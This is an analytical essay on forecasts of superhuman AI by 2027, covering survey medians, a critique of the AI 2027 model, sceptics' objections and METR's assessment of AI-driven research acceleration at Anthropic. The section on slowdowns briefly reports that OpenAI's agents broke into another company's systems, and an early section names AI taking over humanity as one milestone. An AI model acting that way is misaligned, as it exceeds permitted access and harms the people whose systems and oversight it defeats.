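Ord concludes that officials may respond to the wide range of dates by picking whichever one suits them, or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear. It probably won't clear until it is too late for anything except crude emergency measures. He recommends giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then.

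He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or finishing a doctorate. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would probably still be useful. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the government in Washington may be different and China's chip industry may be much stronger, so plans built around today's arrangements would fit badly. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it has no fallback for a later one.

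The clearest weakness in Ord's essay is its choice of milestone. He forecasts "transformative AI", and his examples include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress. These could easily arrive years apart. People could also argue indefinitely about whether an AI that has not tried to take over could do so, and it would take many years to show that unemployment was permanent. Ord accepts that the examples are vague and may arrive at different times, but he knows of no precise milestone that would serve his purpose. If he forecast the date when AI could replace 99% of remote workers, he would have to estimate how hard the last 1% of those jobs are, and then work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

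This seems a fair defence for planning, but the vagueness makes forecasts hard to compare. Nobody can say how much of the gap between Ord's 2038 and Kokotajlo's earlier dates comes from disagreement about technology.

Some people accept the wide distribution and still think most work should assume early arrival. They argue that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon, that the near future is easier to plan for, and that work done for an early arrival will mostly still be useful if AI comes late, while work done for a late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early. A wide distribution also isn't always the right response to new evidence. If METR is right about Anthropic, forecasters should perhaps have narrower and earlier distributions than before, and averaging in older opinions would hide that shift.

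### What groups of forecasters expect

In April 2025, MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The piece compared the AI 2027 scenario's forecast for superhuman coders with the AGI forecasts on two public websites, Metaculus and Manifold. On both sites, the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031. MIRI noted that a superhuman coder isn't the same as AGI.

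Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. It has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first "general AI system". Both require developers to have announced the system publicly. For the harder question, a single system must also, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria.

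Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed its expert panel, along with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

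In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked them for the date when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted by Forethought. In a separate question, it asked about the full automation of every occupation.

| Forecasters | When | Milestone | Median date | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
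| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Under 50% |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Just over 25% in August 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | If it happens before 2100: experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Experts: well under 20% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% |
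| AI Impacts | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 | Under 10% |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for 75%, so the overall median falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

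Different definitions explain a lot of the spread in forecasts. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of full automation, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. On Metaculus, the forecasts for weakly general and general AI are about four years apart. The eighteen-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel is harder to interpret because the panel had a more demanding milestone and was also made up of different people. Separating the two effects would require the same people to answer both questions.

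None of these questions is about the SAR, which could exist inside a company for months before anyone announced it, and none is quite about ASI. Metaculus once asked how long it would take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and a copy of its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* stored in February 2025 gives 42 months. Adding that to the July 2026 median would put superintelligence in roughly early 2032.

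All of the figures in the table predate METR's report, and they moved surprisingly little during a year of rapid progress. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032. A copy of the question on Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in March 2026, and the median was October 2032 by July. The date for weakly general AI moved much further. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed May 2027 in July 2025. Another copy on Longterm Wiki shows April 2028 in the spring of 2026, and the date then moved to August 2028. Some of this is the effect of time passing without the event. Still, forecasters who thought weakly general AI more likely than not by 2027 had changed their minds a year later.

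### Where these groups underestimated progress

The groups with the latest dates have a record of underestimating AI progress, at least on tasks that are easy to score. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, 80 experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and 89 superforecasters had given it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents predicted that AI would not write simple Python programs until 2025, although it could probably do so already.

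The expert panel's more recent forecasts have had similar trouble. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. By late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came about fourteen years before the deadline, though that doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

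In the spring 2026 survey, the panel also predicted the length of the longest software task that, by the end of the year, AI would complete 80% of the time. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts did not expect AI to reach 8 hours until 2030, and the superforecasters did not expect it until 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take under six months if the length doubles every four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concedes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

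Both groups have been revising their forecasts upwards, and the superforecasters have done so faster. In a small pilot by METR (2025) and the institute, with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about AI accelerating its own development. But on the larger panel in 2026, the superforecasters expected both AGI and the 8-hour tasks earlier than the experts did.

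The chance for 2027 is probably somewhat higher than these groups say. It is unclear how much higher, because their known errors are mostly about mathematics, programming and benchmarks, while their late dates are for AI that can do every kind of office work.

### Allowing for a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown, so their forecast has to be lowered before it can be compared with an unconditional one. The size of the reduction depends partly on how likely an SAR by 2027 would still be if a slowdown happened. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives an SAR by 2027 a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 38%. Each additional ten percentage points on the chance of a slowdown lowers the overall chance by another four points.

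This may account for much of the apparent disagreement between Lifland and Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz attached no such condition to his figure for 2027. Someone who thought the SAR 55% likely without a slowdown, and otherwise used the same numbers, would get about 42% overall and could agree with both of them.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast covers the futures in which nobody happens to slow AI development down, while a causal forecast covers what would happen if nobody could. These differ because companies and governments are more likely to slow down when AI is progressing alarmingly fast, so slow progress is overrepresented in the futures without a slowdown.

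Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an SAR by 2027 if nobody could slow down | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% |

If nobody could slow down, the chance of an SAR would be 50%. The overall chance of a slowdown is 30%, as before, but a slowdown happens in half of the fast futures and only a tenth of the slow ones. This lowers the chance of an SAR in the futures without a slowdown to 39%. The chance of an SAR after a slowdown is still 10%, so the overall chance of an SAR is 30%. A forecaster who uses the causal 50% in the first sum gets 38%, which is too high.

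Pauses and a shelved release in 2026 bear on how likely a slowdown is. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its newest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press, and shelved the GPT-6.1 Astra release planned for October, according to Reuters. By late November, however, it had released Astra 6.2.

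Calls for a longer slowdown have grown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed in September that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Later that month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In November Lifland and his co-authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano also called for a pause. OpenAI then published figures on how well its models predict text, proposed using this measure to pace development, and asked other companies to publish theirs, according to thezvi. Companies would need a shared measure like this to check that everyone was keeping an agreement. In the same weeks, senators called for action on AI.

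Companies will stop for a few weeks when something goes wrong, but as of early December 2026 they have not agreed to the longer pause that several influential people want. A pause of a few weeks makes little difference to a forecast for the end of 2027 unless the milestone would otherwise arrive in December. Delaying an SAR into 2028 would take at least three months if it would otherwise appear in September 2027, and more than ten if it would appear in February, as the earliest of Lifland's methods suggests. Every company close to building one would also have to be delayed.

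## The case that 2027 is not credible

Some critics think even a minority chance is too high. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, are not enough on their own. After the AI Futures Project pushed back its dates in 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

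### What today's systems may lack

In an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, Marcus described neural networks as function approximators. Roughly, a network fits a complicated curve through its training examples, so it does well near those examples and can fail badly away from them. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus illustrated this by training a network to copy binary numbers but showing it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who has seen 1010 copied as 1010 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network returned 1110 because the last digit had always been 0 in its training examples.

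Marcus therefore wants hybrid systems, in which a neural network works alongside the explicit rules of ordinary software. He calls this neurosymbolic AI, and he argued for it in a March 2022 *Nautilus* essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His recommendation has held up better than the title, which looked wrong three years later when systems with deep learning at their core reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, two days after METR's report on Anthropic, Marcus said that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 without admitting it.

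Infobae's article on the interview, *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March, Anthropic accidentally released its code, which had more than 500,000 lines, not counting the model itself. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out. That figure doesn't show how much of the system's ability comes from the infrastructure, because a weak model inside the same software might achieve very little.

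If Marcus is right about hybrids, though, his objection to the 2027 forecast is much weaker. Companies already build roughly the kind of system he recommended, so extrapolating from their recent progress means extrapolating the progress of hybrids. He would need another reason to think that hybrids will stall.

His complaint about reliability still stands. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, notes that current systems make basic errors in projects with many steps and generate false information. Even thezvi, who takes 2027 seriously, wrote in late November that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing. A system with these faults can't be called much better than the best humans at nearly everything, though it might still be good at AI research.

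LeCun mainly objects that language models learn from text, whereas people learn largely by watching the world and acting in it. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026) gives his supporting calculation. A large model trains on 20–30 trillion tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text), or 60–90 terabytes at about three bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, which comes to 115 terabytes. So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest models, and the child's data shows how objects behave.

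But most of the child's visual data is redundant, because one moment looks much like the next, and children born blind grow up intelligent without it. Companies also now train many of their models on images and video. The calculation is a good reason to expect trouble with physical tasks, but a much weaker one to expect it with mathematics or programming, where people have already written down most of what a learner needs.

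Some of LeCun's more specific claims have failed. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Models were answering that question correctly within about a year. In 2023 he argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

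The formula assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes. Levent Alpoge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000, thezvi reported. A proof that long would be practically impossible if errors simply accumulated. It also supports Marcus's case for hybrids, because Lean is the sort of rule-based software he wants alongside networks. Outlook India instead describes the hypothesis as unsolved and credits Claude with improving a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, perhaps referring to an earlier result. That result also had a formal proof, so it would count against the formula too.

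Elon Musk responded to the announcement by saying that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that it still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Some people replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that the teenager had had 17 years of training. The second reply more or less restates LeCun's own view that 20 hours is enough because the teenager has spent years watching the world.

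LeCun's answer is a good reply to Musk, who named no model and gave no evidence. It is weaker against the forecast, because neither a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) nor an AI that could automate all white-collar work would need to drive.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a version of the argument that does apply to office work. He pointed out that AI companies were paying for huge numbers of practice tasks to teach models skills that people learn on the job, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this practice was pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job too, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't.

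One reply is that the companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel found this very implausible, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model PowerPoint, so the companies' spending on such skills suggests that they expect models to remain poor at learning.

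If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI can accelerate research a good deal without the ability Patel says it lacks. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An SAR would have to make those contributions, so the ability Patel describes may matter most at the next milestone. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to thezvi.

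If something essential to superintelligence is missing, and discoveries of the necessary size arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of one in the thirteen months before the end of 2027 is about 10%. Somebody would still have to build a system around it in time, so 2027 would be unlikely. To dismiss the date altogether, a critic also has to be confident that no company has already made the discovery and that superintelligence can't be built without it.

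### The model behind the scenario

In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code behind *AI 2027*'s forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. He concluded that the model was not a good reason to start expecting one by 2027.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% weight to a steady exponential and 40% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. That is less than 45 months for any *n*, so the curve reaches any horizon, however long, before the end of 2029.

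On the faster curve, the starting point and the target therefore hardly affect the arrival date. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. Reaching that from a 15-minute horizon takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on the faster curve. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it would need 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but only eight months on the faster curve. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

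The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, even though few inputs affected the result more. The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting acceleration. One was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Another was that the time horizons METR measured had grown faster in 2024–2025 than before. titotal doubted that the first reason applies to language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The faster growth could just as well reflect a one-time move to a steeper exponential.

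The curve also fitted past data badly. Besides shrinking doubling times, the model assumed that AI would speed up research, and it applied this speedup to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. With both accelerations included, the central version of the faster curve missed METR's historical measurements by a wide margin, and the supposed exponential did only somewhat better.

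METR's chart had only eleven data points at the time, and titotal drew six curves, without endorsing any, that someone could defend as fitting the data if they had a plausible excuse for ignoring some points.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | Horizon reaches 10 years (Lifland's requirement) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
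| The forecast's faster curve, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| A steady exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The forecasters preferred their second method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. They showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation instead used different ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed their estimates and promised to make this clearer. titotal withdrew his claim that the write-up had left out the simulation's input,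 but he still thought readers would assume that the fitted curve was used to calculate the result.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several errors, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and agreed to drop an argument about release delays that supported the opposite of their claim. They did not accept his conclusion. They said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that their forecast was still the best available. They also asked what better model people should use, and titotal answered that people should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agreed, but noted that titotal had given no probability for AGI by 2030, and that it is hard to choose between plans without one.

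Lifland had written an update before the critique appeared. It delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years, to a median of 2030 in the preferred method, and treated the 10% as uncertain. It also raised the chance that growth would accelerate at some point to about 90%, for reasons that titotal found even harder to follow. A new model in December 2025 was just as sensitive to whether successive doublings become easier. When one reader set it so that they did not, the automated coder arrived in 2042.

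Horizons have clearly grown faster than METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, but it is still unclear from the data whether they are following a fast exponential or an accelerating curve. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the long-run trend gives just under an hour by May 2026, a steady 4.5-month doubling gives about 1.9 hours, and the accelerating curve, without the research speedups, gives about 2.4. METR's figure that month was 3.1 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks, and starting two months earlier puts 3.1 hours between the last two curves. Those two curves reach Lifland's ten-year requirement about three years apart.

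The present case for 2027 relies mostly on METR's assessment of Anthropic and no longer depends on this model. Critics have since challenged the horizons themselves. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. titotal's point about assumptions also applies to the newer methods, several of which extend a short recent trend and differ over how fast it will accelerate. He showed that the 2025 model was weak evidence for an early date, but not that the date is wrong. On that, he said only that he was confident better software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, and he did not argue for this in his critique.

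### Capability and its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and getting people to adopt the products. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganize buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

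Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, gives a more everyday example of the obstacles. Language models write excellent emails, but they can't easily follow up on a conversation between colleagues if nobody has told them what was said. She also describes an argument that adding many brilliant minds may speed science up less than one would expect if discoveries tend to come when the surrounding knowledge is ready for them. Its examples are Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection.

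Most of this concerns the effects of AI and doesn't establish when AI will have the capability. An AI could outperform every expert in the world while hospitals were still negotiating contracts to use it. To count as TED-AI, it only has to be able to automate all white-collar work, even if nobody uses it that way. The argument for 2027 also depends on AI being useful inside AI companies, where slow adoption is least likely because the developers are the first users.

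In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to what industry insiders say. Sales and share prices are good evidence about AI's effects so far, but they may reveal little about unreleased systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor do dispute the date in one respect, arguing that many abilities depend on real-world experience, so slow adoption also slows the development of better AI. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, have had to expand gradually and learn from each stage. If most expert work is like this, an SAR could exist for years before AI mastered everything else. Tadepalli raised a similar possibility about the step from the SAR to TED-AI.

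They also question whether superintelligence is a coherent target, because they don't think intelligence is a single scale on which AI passes humans. They argue that people owe much of their power to tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI and other technology. They expect AI to far surpass such people at few real-world tasks. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

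This is a reasonable complaint about the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, which requires a scale of ability that most professions lack. The definition of the SAR requires only a comparison with a human team working without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI with people who use it, so they could accept an SAR in 2027 and still deny that superintelligence had arrived or was about to.

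In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that a strong enough AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So part of their disagreement is about whether such a system is coming soon, but a reader could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still expect superintelligence by 2027.

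### Who benefits from an early date

In 2025 Marcus called documents like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want people to think AGI is imminent so that they can raise enormous sums. In the interview that Infobae covered, he said companies don't advertise their hybrid engineering partly because a simple story attracts investors more easily. The companies do have a financial motive. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to review its internal data.

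A company's financial motive for predicting superintelligence by 2027 makes its prediction less informative. Suppose a company would announce a 2027 date 90% of the time if the date were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because investors like the announcement either way. Someone who had given 2027 a 20% chance should then move to only 22% on hearing it. The announcement is very weak evidence for the date, but it gives no reason to go below 20%. A critic who wants a lower figure needs another reason, such as Patel's argument about learning on the job.

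The more the forecast relies on claims from the companies, the less credible it is. Amodei's predictions deserve a large discount. METR's assessment deserves a smaller one because METR is independent and reached its own conclusions, though it used data that Anthropic supplied. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still can't examine what is driving the speedup.

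It also matters whether the companies believe what they say. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, warned that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction but valued Coxon's account as evidence of what people at those companies think. If many employees privately expect superintelligence soon, the early dates are more than a sales pitch. The dates could still be wrong, and people who have staked their careers on a technology may find it easy to believe in. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down is hard to explain as fundraising, although it also advertises how powerful he thinks his product is.

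The sceptics have interests too. Marcus has written a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, arguing that AI is on the wrong path. LeCun left Meta to build "world models", his alternative to language models, at the start-up AMI Labs. The company stands to gain if investors decide that language models are a dead end. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed his plans for the company and called Amodei "deluded". Anyone who discounts Amodei's date because he has something to sell should discount LeCun's verdict on language models for the same reason.

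## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The argument for superintelligence by 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research. For most of 2026, outsiders could judge whether this was happening only from what the companies published about themselves. On 5 November, METR published better evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main cause. If so, AI is already speeding up its own development at one leading company, but the doubled pace doesn't show whether this speed-up will keep causing further ones.

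### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined a lot of internal data, which by thezvi's account included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the training algorithms had become, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

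METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also records that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

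METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing the redacted evidence therefore probably wouldn't settle the matter, but it would at least let other people check whether METR's interpretation was the most natural one.

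### How firm the doubling is

The doubling is an estimate for October 2026 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted it. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is less sure how far it extends to vaguer work.

Outsiders can examine the evidence from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

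The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the error in each model's score. But an index of this kind has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. A different assumption stretches or shrinks the top of the scale, which changes the size of the recent rise. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

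The unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. METR could put them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most employees gained access to each one. With the public models alone, as thezvi concedes, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. That is harder to argue once the newer models are included. The newer models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

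When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores may be the better guide.

Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. As an invented example, say the company used to gain 10 points a year when its resources should have produced 13, and it now gains 19. Its growth would be 1.9 times its old rate, but only about 1.5 times the rate it should have had then.

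METR lists this among the ways its estimate could be wrong, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. The list, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also includes reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

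Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show how much better its successor is.

### How much of it is due to AI

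METR calls its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration very uncertain. At twice the old pace, the increase equals one unit of the old pace, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This is the figure that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts in November. The result depends on AI's share as much as on the total:

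| Total acceleration | AI's multiplier if it accounts for 80% | AI's multiplier if it accounts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The interviews are some evidence that AI caused a large share of the acceleration, but they don't establish it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

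AI contributes to its own development mostly by assisting researchers. It can't yet make the most important contributions on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

The main rival explanation is greater spending, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue accounts for much of the change. AI companies do have more to spend. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026.

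METR rules out one version of this argument, because it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also spend money on researchers, training data, and chips for experiments, and the published findings don't rule those out as causes. The explanations also overlap, because running many AI agents is expensive. If Anthropic doubles its spending on agents and gets more research done, both the money and the AI are responsible. To separate their effects, one would need to know what Anthropic would have achieved by spending the same money on people, and no public data seem to show that.

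### Why workers report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report gains far above METR's estimate. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering them and a gain in individual productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

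People's answers also depend a lot on what they are asked. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their speed by a factor of 3, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. METR had some doubts even about the lower figures.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a genuine fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful.

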